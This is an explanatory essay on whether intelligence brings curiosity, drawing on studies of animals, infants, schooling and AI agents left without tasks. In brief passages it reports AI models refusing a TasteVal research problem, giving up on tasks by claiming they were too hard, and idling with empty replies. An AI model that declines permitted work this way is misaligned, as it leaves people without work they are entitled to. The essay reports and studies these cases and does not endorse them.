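### People who would if they could

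It seems obvious that most people don't organise their lives around discovery or creation. American time-use records show that people spend far more of their free time watching television than studying. But these records only show what people do in their current circumstances. A cleaner with two jobs and three children may watch television at ten in the evening because she is too tired to read, and her record would look the same if reading bored her.

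Lack of schooling can also look like lack of interest. On Schmidhuber's theory, people find something interesting while they are making progress in understanding it. Someone who never learned the mathematics can't make progress with a paper on quantum gravity, so it will be as dull to them as static on a television screen. A physicist may conclude that they don't care how the universe works, even though they might have cared a great deal after five years of lessons.

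An experiment could test whether people who don't study lack interest or opportunity. Suppose that 20 out of 100 factory workers study something in their spare time, and that their employer then offers everyone a year off on full pay with free tuition. If 70 of them now study, most of the 80 who didn't study before had lacked time or money. If only 22 do, most had lacked interest. The second result would still leave some doubt, because a year might be too short to overcome a bad experience of school.

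Comparing faculty with assembly-line workers can't settle whether love of knowledge is the taste of an educated minority. The two groups differ in education, income and working hours, and universities pay faculty to think. Some professors might enjoy thinking much less if they had spent twenty years on an assembly line.

People's stated values give a different impression from how they spend their evenings. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who has compared values across dozens of countries, groups curiosity and creativity with freedom and independence under "self-direction". People in most countries tend to rank self-direction near the top of their values and "stimulation", which covers novelty and excitement, near the bottom. This is some evidence against the view that only an educated minority loves knowledge, though self-direction may rank high more because of freedom than curiosity. Someone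 can also value discovery without much drive to discover anything, as when a rich person leaves a fortune to an observatory.

The minority view also depends on what counts as discovery. Cegłowski's roommate had plenty of ability and apparently plenty of time, and he spent both on World of Warcraft. The game is an enormous invented world with places to explore and skills to learn, so under Schmidhuber's theory much of his playing would probably count as curiosity. People also experiment with recipes, breed roses, memorise the results of every match their team has played, and want to know why their cousin's marriage ended.

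If all of this counts, people who love finding things out may well be the majority. If only science, scholarship and art count, they are probably a minority, and an educated one. But then the educated-minority view is about a taste for certain subjects and institutions, which is much narrower than a love of knowledge. It would still be a good objection to anyone who expects a superintelligence to pursue academic work, but a weaker one to someone who only expects it to be curious about something.

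### Openness among the Tsimane

The most widely used model of personality describes people by five broad traits. One of them, openness, covers curiosity, imagination and an interest in art and ideas. Researchers have found the five traits in more than 50 societies, but mostly by testing literate people, very often students. If openness appeared only among such people, that would support the idea that education produces the love of knowledge.

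In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues tested the Big Five model of personality among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. Interviewers read a questionnaire aloud to 632 adults with an average of 1.2 years of schooling. If openness is a single trait, people who call themselves inventive should also tend to say they are original and like art, but the Tsimane's answers were only weakly correlated. The openness questions scored 0.54 on a standard measure of consistency, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Their similarity to the American pattern was 0.59, far below the 0.90 that would indicate a good match.

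The answers grouped in other ways. People who called themselves inventive also tended to say they were energetic and hard-working, while those who called themselves original tended to say they were outgoing and forgiving. Gurven and colleagues suggest that Tsimane personalities differ mainly in how sociable and helpful people are and in how industrious they are. In *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (2018), van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues later interpreted Tsimane personality as one general trait, which they link to social effectiveness.

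The Tsimane do not necessarily lack curiosity. This kind of analysis shows which characteristics vary together, not how much of them people have. If everyone in a village were intensely curious, curiosity would not distinguish one villager from another, and no openness trait would show up. The Tsimane rated themselves an average of 4.00 out of 5 for having diverse interests and 4.10 for being inventive.

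One answer fits the minority view better, since the average for liking to reflect was only 2.65. But when the researchers asked 430 adults about their husbands and wives, the average was 3.64, so the lower figure may depend as much on how people describe themselves as on how much they reflect. Schooling made little difference to the overall result. The openness answers were more consistent among Tsimane who had been to school (0.59 compared with 0.46) and slightly closer to the American pattern (0.64 compared with 0.58), but they fell well short of both benchmarks. This is a weak test of what education does, because even the schooled Tsimane had usually spent only a few years in class and still lived much like their neighbours.

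### Whose tastes a machine might inherit

Even if love of knowledge is a minority taste, a superintelligence might acquire it from the minority that builds it. According to Bostrom, if engineers made a digital mind by copying a human brain in detail, the copy might start with that person's motives and keep some of them after becoming superintelligent. He warns that the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt those motives.

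What the machine wanted would then depend heavily on whose brain the engineers copied. Someone picked at random would enjoy thinking an average amount, and might want the copy to spend its time with copies of their family. Scientists who volunteered their own brains would be more likely to produce a machine that wanted to do science. Their forecast that a superintelligence would love knowledge would come true only because they had supplied a brain that already did.

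## Curiosity in infants, animals and people without schooling

Psychologists have found curiosity in monkeys and babies, neither of which has had any schooling. This is the main evidence against the minority view that people get their love of finding things out from education.

### Monkeys that worked for nothing

Around 1950 Harry Harlow, at the University of Wisconsin, gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles with no reward for solving them, and the monkeys kept solving them day after day. Many psychologists in the 1940s had followed Clark Hull in thinking that animals act to relieve bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, which would give a well-fed monkey no reason to do a puzzle. Sidowski and Lindsley write in their memoir of him, *Harry Frederick Harlow*, that food, water and sex proved neither necessary nor sufficient to set off the puzzle-solving.

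*The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* recounts that Harlow's monkeys explored the puzzles less once he introduced rewards for playing with them. If they had been exploring because they had learned earlier in life that handling things leads to food, the rewards should have made them keener. Harlow coined the term "intrinsic motivation" for what he saw.

His colleague Robert Butler showed in 1953 that monkeys would also work just to look at something. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* describes a version the two men published the next year, in which monkeys in a dimly lit box quickly learned to solve puzzles to reach a door with a view into the next room. They worked harder to see a toy train than a bowl of fruit.

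These experiments may exaggerate how curious monkeys normally are, because a monkey in a dim box has little else to do. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* reports that captive monkeys, and wild monkeys used to people, were more willing to approach and handle unfamiliar objects than wild monkeys not used to people. Familiarity with humans and their belongings seemed to matter more than danger or lack of spare time in the wild. The same species can therefore look curious or incurious depending on how its members live, so people who don't read in the evenings may not be incurious by nature.

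More recent work asks what monkeys are curious about. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no reward. Pressing a button made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. With one button it came up in almost the same place every time. With another its position varied moderately, around a centre that moved after every five presses. In a second experiment, a moderate button competed with one that made the puppet appear anywhere at random. Monkeys have favourite colours and sides, so the researchers compared these choices with choices in a version that played the sounds but showed no puppet:

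| Alternative to the moderate button | Monkeys | Chose moderate, no puppet | Chose moderate, with puppet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet in nearly the same place | 8 | 47.5% | 57.1% |
| Puppet anywhere at random | 5 | 46.4% | 59.9% |

In the first experiment, the monkeys also took about half as long to press the moderate button again as to press the other one again. This is roughly what Schmidhuber's theory predicts, since a puppet that never moves is like the dark room and one that moves at random is like static. But the effect is modest and comes from very few animals, and in the first experiment the monkeys responded more slowly as the sessions went on.

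### Paying for news that changes nothing

Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings will choose an option that signals early whether food is coming, even though they can't act on the information. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, pigeons and starlings still choose it when it yields only a fifth as much food as the alternative.

Wanting information for its own sake is only one possible explanation for this behaviour. A pigeon may just like the light that means food, much as a dog gets excited at the sight of its lead. Pigeons don't seem to want a signal that can only bring bad news, though a curious bird would want that information too. Starlings may choose the informative option because in the wild it would usually bring them more food, since a bird that learns there is none can leave and look elsewhere. In the laboratory, the bird can't use the information this way.

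Evidence from other species makes curiosity a more plausible explanation. Rats choose the informative option even when they get no distinct signal that food is coming, though they stop when choosing it means giving up a lot. Goldfish learned how the two options worked but showed no preference for the informative one. Goldfish also learn by association, so they should have preferred it if a liking for good-news signals were enough to explain the other animals' choices. The researchers who tested the goldfish suspect that some species have evolved a separate mechanism for reducing uncertainty.

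Ajuwon and colleagues find the case most convincing for rhesus macaques. These monkeys want information more when the outcome is more uncertain, and they like to find out what they would have won from an option they didn't choose. Brain cells that track the value of food and water also track how much the monkeys value information.

How much an animal will give up for information doesn't seem to depend on its intelligence. Pigeons will give up more than rats will, but that hardly shows that pigeons are more intelligent. If curiosity grew with intelligence, as the intrinsic view suggests, we would expect a clearer pattern.

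### Babies and impossible toys

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 babies aged 11 months. In one event, a toy rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, toward a solid wall. When the experimenter lifted the screen, some babies saw the toy resting against the wall, and others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through it. Every baby had ten seconds to look.

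The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a hidden speaker played a sound, such as a squeak. Babies who had seen the impossible event learned to connect the sound with the toy, but those who had seen the ordinary event showed no sign of learning it. Seeing an impossible event didn't help babies learn about a different toy introduced afterwards, so surprise had not simply made them more alert.

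In the last experiment, 40 babies had a minute to play with the toy from the event and a new one. After an ordinary event they explored both about equally, but after an impossible one they preferred the toy from the event. Babies who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, while babies who had seen one stay in the air without support tended to drop it.

Stahl and Feigenson interpret this as testing hypotheses. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a simpler account, in which an unexpected change makes babies try more varied actions and they gradually keep the informative ones. That doesn't easily explain why the babies banged the object after one event and dropped it after the other. But each group had only ten babies, and the result for dropping fell just short of statistical significance.

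A later study is better evidence that babies want an explanation. In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) repeated the wall event with 46 babies and again found more exploration after the impossible version. They then showed other babies the same impossible event, but afterwards revealed a large hole in the wall. These babies showed no special interest in the toy. The result held in a third experiment, where the babies who looked longest at the hole ignored the toy most. If the babies had explored only because surprise excited them, seeing the hole should have made no difference.

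Parents who bring a baby to a university laboratory may be highly educated, but they are unlikely to have taught an 11-month-old to be puzzled by a toy that seems to go through a wall.

### Wanting to know why

Animals may be curious about new things without wanting this kind of explanation. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* (Smith, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) compared three-year-old children with 17 kea, a famously inquisitive parrot from New Zealand. Both groups learned to push a block into a box to release a reward. On some trials, the researchers secretly disconnected the mechanism and delivered the reward by hand, so the child or bird still received it. After each trial, the subject had 30 seconds to explore the box and could peek inside.

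Fifteen of the 17 kea peeked at least once, a larger share than among the children. But only the children were more likely to peek when the box had failed than when it had worked, especially when the researcher was out of the room. It seems the kea liked looking into boxes, whereas the children also wanted to know what had gone wrong.

Earlier studies had similar but less clear results. In one experiment, researchers secretly weighted a normal-looking block so that it would not stand up. Five-year-olds inspected the block, but chimpanzees did not. The chimpanzees lost their food reward when the block fell, so they may have been thinking about the food. Yale Daily News reported that capuchin monkeys failed to investigate a cause when there was no immediate reward. The psychologist David Rand, who was not involved in the study, commented that the monkeys "may not be less smart, but may instead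 just care less".

A defender of the intrinsic view could fairly say that the most intelligent species is the one that wants explanations. But humans also differ from kea in having language and a very long childhood, and we can't tell from one species which of these differences matters. The kea were also all adults. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* notes that younger great apes are more curious about objects than older ones, so comparing grown parrots with small children may be unfair to the parrots.

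### Children's questions in four communities

A defender of the minority view might accept all this but argue that children soon lose the habit of asking for explanations unless educated adults encourage it. Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013) provide some evidence on this in *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*. They analysed the speech of 96 children aged three and five, recorded in 1978 and 1979 among the Garifuna in Belize, the Logoli in Kenya, the Newars in Nepal and Samoans in American Samoa. Observers sought out each child 30 to 35 times and wrote down the first thing the child said or did to someone else.

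They compared the results with Michelle Chouinard's 2007 monograph *Children's questions*, which drew on long recordings of four American children. They also mention a study from 1933, based on written records of children's conversations. The last column of this table combines the other two:

| Children | Share of utterances that sought information | Share of those questions that sought an explanation | Utterances for each explanatory question |
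|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-Western communities | 10.0% | 4.5% | 225 |
| Four American children | 13.3% | 24.3% | 31 |
| Children in the 1933 study | about 13% | 8% | about 93 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked questions overall, though a comparison with only four American children could easily miss a real difference. The non-Western children mostly asked where things were, what people were doing and what others wanted. They hardly ever asked for explanations, which the researchers counted as any question containing "why", "how" or "what about". They asked 12 such questions in 2,705 utterances, and none came from the Logoli.

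Gauvain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most mothers in these communities said that children should be obedient and respectful, and asking a parent "why" might sound like defiance. The children also worked alongside adults from an early age, so they could see for themselves what most activities were for. One Newar boy, a shopkeeper's son, asked three of the 12 explanatory questions. He spent his days in the shop, where he presumably heard customers ask questions all the time.

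The American children may be the unusual ones. They were usually at home with their mothers, while only 27 percent of the questions in the other communities went to a parent. One American child, looking at a picture of a boy painting, asked why the boy was painting, then asked "why" again after each of the mother's answers. The rate in the 1933 study was only about twice that of the non-Western children, although that study included children as young as 18 months, who rarely ask for explanations.

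A 1980s study of girls in Britain found that those from middle-class homes asked more explanatory questions than those from working-class homes. How often a girl asked "why" was unrelated to her IQ but was related to how well her mother answered. This suggests that children learn to ask for explanations partly by getting them, which counts somewhat against the intrinsic view.

These studies give the minority view some support, because asking "why" aloud does seem to depend on upbringing. But they record only what children say, and a child who has learned that "why" is rude may still wonder, so the figures are better evidence about manners than about interest. Gauvain and colleagues don't doubt that children everywhere are curious.

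### Trackers and idle curiosity

None of the four communities lived by hunting and gathering, as all humans once did. Louis Liebenberg, who has worked with San hunters in the Kalahari, argues in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that tracking animals may be the origin of science. On hard ground, tracks often disappear. A skilled tracker then forms a hypothesis, for example that the antelope was heading for shade in the midday heat. The tracker works out where the next signs should be if that is true, and looks there. If there are none, the tracker tries another hypothesis.

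If Liebenberg is right, people reasoned scientifically long before there were schools. But a hungry tracker has a practical reason to find an antelope, so tracking is clearer evidence of ability than of curiosity. Detailed knowledge of animals that nobody eats or fears would be better evidence of curiosity.

The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Higher Learning in America* (1918) that all humans have a native "idle curiosity", meaning curiosity that serves no further purpose. He thought it had produced myths in some societies and modern science in others, as people explained the world in whatever terms their way of life made familiar. Veblen had no experiments to support this. The baby studies now lend some support to the idea that the impulse is native, but they can't show whether it produced both myths and modern science.

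### An impulse and a life's work

A baby who bangs a toy for 30 seconds may share a motive with an astronomer who studies one kind of star for decades, but the astronomer needs more than that motive. The babies in Perez and Feigenson's study lost interest once they had seen the hole in the wall. An astronomer has to see new questions in each answer, which usually takes years of training, and also needs telescopes, colleagues who notice mistakes, and a salary. Veblen's own book is about universities, which he thought should serve idle curiosity and keep business interests out.

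The minority view is therefore probably wrong about the impulse to investigate, which appears in babies, in people with little or no schooling and in some other animals. It may well be right that few people devote their lives to knowledge, and that those who do depend on institutions most people have never had access to. Spending centuries on science would take that kind of devotion, so monkeys' interest in puzzles is not evidence that a superintelligence would do it.

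But the things that keep most people from such a life might not stop a superintelligence. It wouldn't have to look after children or work a second job, and it might already know enough mathematics to find quantum gravity interesting. If it had even the ordinary human impulse to investigate, it might follow that impulse much further than most people can.

### From animals to machines

Animals are a weaker guide to whether a superintelligence would have the impulse. Monkeys, rats and humans may all have inherited curiosity from a common ancestor, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Ajuwon and colleagues propose testing cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from ours about 500 million years ago, but nobody has yet run these choice experiments on any invertebrate. If cuttlefish also wanted information they couldn't use, curiosity would probably have evolved more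 than once, in very different brains. Even then, it would have evolved each time in animals with short lives and brains that nobody could copy, and Branwen argues that machines differ in both ways.

The animals are more informative if we think of evolution as a kind of training. A starling that gives something up to get information it can't use would then resemble the artificial agent that kept collecting useless keys.

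A machine that learned in a world with many surprises and few rewards might well acquire something like a monkey's curiosity. But goldfish also evolved, and they learned what the experiment required without showing any interest in information they couldn't use. A machine trained differently might likewise learn its tasks without becoming curious, however intelligent it became.

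## What present AI systems show

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting human writing and then by earning rewards on tasks. Unlike animals, they can tell us that they are curious, but what they do when given free time or a free choice is better evidence of what they want. How well they explore or do research mostly shows ability, though it can also show whether good research requires a wish to know.

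### Exploring when it pays

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same lever-pulling games and told both to collect as much reward as possible. The simpler game had two levers with fixed average rewards and lasted ten pulls. The harder one had four levers whose average rewards drifted over 300 pulls.

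A player can explore at random or can deliberately try the levers it knows least about. To measure the second habit, the researchers assumed that a player scores each lever roughly like this and tends to pull the one with the higher score:

score = expected payment + φ × uncertainty

Suppose one lever has an expected payment of 52 and an uncertainty of 2, and another has an expected payment of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. If φ is 0, the scores are 52 and 50, so the player favours the first lever. If φ is 0.5, the scores are 53 and 55, so the player favours the second, less familiar lever. A player with a negative φ avoids unfamiliar levers.

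Models that answered immediately chose more randomly than people and did little deliberate exploring. Reasoning before each choice generally raised φ, and in the simple game OpenAI's o3-mini went above the human level. In the drifting game, even the reasoning models did much less deliberate exploring than people. This looks more like poor strategy than a lack of curiosity, because trying unfamiliar levers is useful in these games, and even an agent that cared only about payment would do it.

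In another game, Little Alchemy 2, discovery is the whole aim. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to make new elements, but only about one pair in 75 produces anything. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared four models with records of 29,493 human players:

| Player | Average number of elements found within 500 tries |
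|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small version | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, large version | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Most of the models chose elements mainly because they had rarely used them. People also favoured elements that would open up many new combinations, and o1 did so even more strongly. The element "human", for example, leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads to only one. The comparison is a little unfair to people, since 90 percent of them stopped before 500 tries. o1 may also have known some of the answers, because players have published lists of them online.

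Some models also had trouble abandoning a bad idea. In *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025), models and people guessed concepts from clues in a board game. When both found the answer, the models needed fewer guesses, but they often stuck with a wrong interpretation that people would have revised. But all these models date from 2024 and 2025. By late 2026, a newer one was choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts.

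### Left alone with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each, telling them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles. The agents could keep notes between cycles and message a human operator, but could not act on anything else.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. In four they ran experiments on themselves, and in the other seven they philosophised about their own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. One o3 agent outlined how ants mark routes with scent, thought of adding a scent that warns other ants away, and turned the idea into an algorithm. It wrote a program to test the algorithm and couldn't run it, but found four bugs by working through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin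 its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and called its failed prediction an "exciting discovery".

The instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so exploration was in effect the task, even though the behaviour looks like curiosity. Each agent also had few subjects to explore besides itself, because it had only its notes and an operator. Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for the behaviour is training on human text.

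Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave agents more to investigate. They built folders of records for four imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing, and hid problems in them that a careful reader could find. Ten models, mostly small or older ones, went through 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Some runs had an open-ended instruction such as "Do what you want", while others asked for a short summary of the files:

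| Instruction | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced something or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Write a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

Over all the runs, the agents spent 27.3 percent of their turns rereading files and only 7.9 percent reading a record for the first time, so the 96.9 percent may not mean that these models were very curious. A file changed only if the agent changed it. A curious reader might learn something from a second reading, but on Schmidhuber's theory a fifth reading should be as uninteresting as the dark room.

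In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some of this rereading may have been a way of waiting. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents could talk to people and to each other on Discord. They mostly reacted to messages and started little on their own, partly because their software did not support long self-directed work.

### Thirty hours on an island

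The most striking evidence of something like curiosity comes from *Is this machine playing?* by Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026). They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent had 30 hours and no task. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the agent's working memory, leaving only the files the agent had written. If an agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue.

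The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled with the rock and spelled words in cubes. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block thrown in mid-jump went surprisingly high, and guessed that the block inherited the thrower's velocity. If so, a block thrown while the agent was falling should rise less than one thrown from the ground. The agent tried it, and the block reached 8.07 units instead of 8.77. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed the mid-jump technique.

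The agents' discoveries were useful later. When the researchers asked them to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point within an hour, agents with 30 hours of notes averaged 10.3 objects and newcomers averaged 3.5. The agents did not know these tests were coming. But an agent that suspected it would eventually get a task would also have a reason to explore, so we cannot tell from the learning alone why these agents explored.

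One agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. The agent realised that this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. On most throws, the program had grabbed the block again just after releasing it. The agent cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules, although nobody had asked for a record. This is some evidence that it wanted a true result and not just an impressive one. But developers train coding assistants to check their programs, so this may have been a trained habit.

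Another agent spent most of its time drawing figures on the ground with the cubes, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. It deliberately chose a new subject each hour. Early on, it wrongly noted that jumping was useless for climbing. It never corrected this mistake, and it never reached a raised platform in 30 hours. A taste for creating therefore does not guarantee much interest in learning about the world.

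The main instructions described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues removed this description in five further runs and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the description but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. The description was therefore probably not what made the Claude agents so active.

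Among three Claude models, the more capable ones played more. A language model judge scored Opus 4.7 about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each of four signs of play. The intrinsic view predicts a pattern like this. But GPT-5.5 is also highly capable, and it spent much of its time resting or tidying its files. The GPT-5.5 agents used different coding software, which may explain part of the gap. The rest fits the training view better, because differences in training between companies could produce it even in models of similar ability.

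### Choosing between tasks

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tests which tasks its models prefer and publishes the results in "system cards", its reports on new models. *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model would choose it. Mythos Preview preferred difficult tasks more strongly than any other model tested, and was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

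Mythos Preview's liking for difficulty resembles a high score on the need for cognition questionnaire and, like such a score, may reflect a love of puzzles more than curiosity. This liking also seems to have limits. *Model Welfare Assessment*, a summary of another part of the card, reports that the model sometimes gave up on a task, claiming that it was too difficult. During training, its signs of distress came from repeated failure and errors in its reasoning.

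Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so these qualities unsurprisingly predict their choices. It may also have trained them to be interested in exploration, since its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, includes intellectual curiosity. A preference that comes from training can still be a final goal. But a model trained to be curious is little evidence about whether intelligence leads to curiosity without such training.

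Models may also learn how to talk about their preferences. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them. About six weeks later, in *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi had the impression that the next version was more focused on its tasks, at the expense of "whimsy and curiosity". If that impression is right, an update can make a model act less curious, perhaps without the company intending it.

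### Research on problems that people set

Researchers need to choose good experiments as well as carry them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code so that coding skill could not be mistaken for scientific skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

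At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the researchers kept the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as these best attempts, so it would typically take about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. With only eight problems, the estimate of 2.3 is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

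This supports the instrumental view's claim that a machine can investigate brilliantly to serve a goal someone else has given it. Opus 5.5 had a score to raise, and each experiment was useful for raising it. The test doesn't rule out curiosity, but curiosity isn't needed to explain the model's success.

Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of good research taste, but TasteVal doesn't test this because it always supplies the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing it. It showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for guessing. A low score might mean that the model has poor judgement or that its interests differ from the researchers'.

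AI systems have also done original work in theoretical physics. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified a set of expressions, spotted a pattern in them and proposed a general formula. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. The result shows ability, but we can't tell from a correct formula whether the model cared about the answer. Even if a machine chose to work on a famous problem unprompted, it might do so only because it had learned from its training text that scientists admire people who solve such problems.

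Deutsch wanted a machine to explain why it chose its problem. A machine would give better evidence of its own interests if it kept returning to a question nobody had asked and nobody would reward it for answering.

### Whether outside input rules out a motive

Franceschelli and Musolesi write that today's agents are "not intrinsically motivated and work only on external inputs", though they accept that these agents can produce new, surprising and valuable things. They describe a program that runs a language model in a loop, giving it the user's request and the latest results each time. The model predicts what text should come next, and the program carries out any action that the text contains.

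Whether an agent acts without outside input is a poor test of its motivation, because what starts an activity is different from what the activity aims at. Someone who studies beetles only after an alarm clock wakes them is still interested in beetles. The agents on the island fail this test because each started with the message "Begin" and needed automatic messages to keep going, but the message "Begin" did not mention juggling.

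Franceschelli and Musolesi also describe intrinsic motivation as an interest in the task itself, or as choosing and changing a task to make it more enjoyable. This is a better criterion, and some island agents partly met it. One built a monument, surrounded it with eight cubes, and challenged itself to hop around the whole circle without touching the ground. It had made a simple walk harder for no outside benefit. This doesn't show that the agent enjoyed the challenge, but an agent can want something, in this report's sense, without feeling anything.

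They also argue that an agent can't act intentionally if it can't refuse to respond. The evidence on this is mixed. Opus 5.5 and another Claude model refused to work on one of the eight TasteVal problems, and some island agents answered the automatic messages with a single full stop and did nothing. A full stop is still technically a response, so these agents could decline an activity but couldn't leave the loop.

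Their remaining objections are that agents don't learn continually and probably aren't conscious. The island agents did learn, but only through notes that the same unchanged model reread every hour. An interest could perhaps survive in such notes, just as a person with severe amnesia might continue a project from a diary. If creativity requires consciousness, no behaviour on the island could show whether the agents were creative. But a superintelligence without consciousness could still spend centuries on science, so we don't need to know whether it is conscious to answer what it would do.

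### Why a model's word is weak evidence

People often write that they are curious. A model that has learned to continue such writing will produce similar sentences when they fit, whether or not it has a goal of learning. This also applies to a model told it is free to do what it wants. In stories and essays, minds that are suddenly freed often wonder what they are, and Claude Opus 4.1 did this in all three of its runs.

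A model calling an unsolved problem fascinating is very weak evidence that it wants knowledge for its own sake, because we would expect it to say this either way. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has this desire. Suppose also that it would call the problem fascinating 95 percent of the time if it did, and 90 percent of the time if it had only learned to write as curious people do. Hearing it say so should then raise our estimate to only about 21 percent.

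A model's description of itself may depend very little on the model. Szeider asked the agents to rate their own experience from 1 (none at all) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Grok 4 gave itself a 1 after each of its own runs. When Szeider had it continue the conversations that Claude Sonnet 4 had produced and asked again, its average rating was 9.3. Grok apparently answered in keeping with Sonnet's earlier words, which were now part of its input.

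These ratings were about experience, not curiosity, but a model's reports of fascination could depend on the conversation in the same way. Watching what a model does instead of relying on its reports only partly solves the problem, because people have written a lot about castaways, inventors and children with building blocks, so an agent on an island has many examples of what a curious character would do there.

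### Separating a goal from a manner

Researchers could offer a language model the same choice the starlings had, whether to give up some reward for useless information, while removing the cues that encourage a model to act curious. Suppose a model earns 100 points for a routine job. Before finishing, it can press a key that takes away 5 points and reveals a new fact, which can't help with this job or any later one. Another key also takes away 5 points but reveals only a fact the model already knows. The keys have meaningless names, and the model learns what they do by trying them.

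A model that presses both keys equally often is probably just trying things. One that keeps giving up reward for new facts, but rarely for old ones, is doing so to learn. Suppose a model that wants knowledge for its own sake has an 80 percent chance of doing this, and one that only sounds curious has a 20 percent chance. If we had put the chance that the model wants knowledge for its own sake at 20 percent, seeing this behavior would raise it to 50 percent. Hearing the model call something fascinating would raise it far less.

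The researchers could then vary the situation to separate the possible motives further:

| Situation | Wants knowledge only as a means | Has a curious manner | Wants knowledge for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useless new fact costs 5 points | Doesn't pay | Pays mainly when the scene calls for a curious character | Often pays |
| The instructions describe it as a bored clerk | Doesn't pay | Stops paying | Still pays if the rules allow it |
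| It can learn a fact silently or write excitedly about the mystery without learning the answer | Has no preference | Prefers to write | Prefers to learn |

The choice between learning silently and writing excitedly is probably the most revealing, because it forces the model to give up either curiosity or the display of it, which usually occur together. Anthropic's test of task preferences doesn't separate the two, because a model can choose an exploratory task out of curiosity or to display curiosity.

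A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model with a strong habit of maximising its score might refuse to give up points to look, even if it was curious. The researchers should therefore also try a version where looking doesn't lower the score, and then gradually increase the penalty. They would have to watch for models that recognised the test and did what they thought the researchers wanted.

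A model might pass every version because its habit of acting curious affected all of its choices. By Armstrong's outside test, it would then have knowledge as a goal, however the habit began. It might still drop the habit if it became able to rewrite itself, and no test of its present choices can rule that out.

To test whether models give up points for useless facts because they imitate people, researchers could train two models on the same tasks, but remove as many descriptions of curious people as possible from one model's training text. The filter would miss some, since curiosity is implicit in much of what people write. But if the model trained on the filtered text gave up as many points for useless facts as the other, it probably didn't learn to do so mainly by copying people.

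## What an agent that wanted only knowledge would do

It is hard to tell from a language model's behaviour whether it wants knowledge, but theorists can define an agent that wants nothing else and work out what it would do. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau did this in 2011 in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. His agent resembles AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that considers every computable world. Unlike AIXI, it doesn't need anyone to define its rewards, because its only goal is to learn which world it is in.

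The agent starts with a list of possible worlds. Each is a computer program that takes the agent's actions and produces its observations, and shorter programs start with a higher probability. Every observation eliminates the programs that would have produced something else. Suppose 1,000 equally likely programs remain. Half of them predict that pulling a lever will ring a bell, and the other half predict silence. Pulling the lever will eliminate 500 programs whatever happens, so the agent pulls it. It ignores a second lever if all 1,000 programs predict the same result from pulling it.

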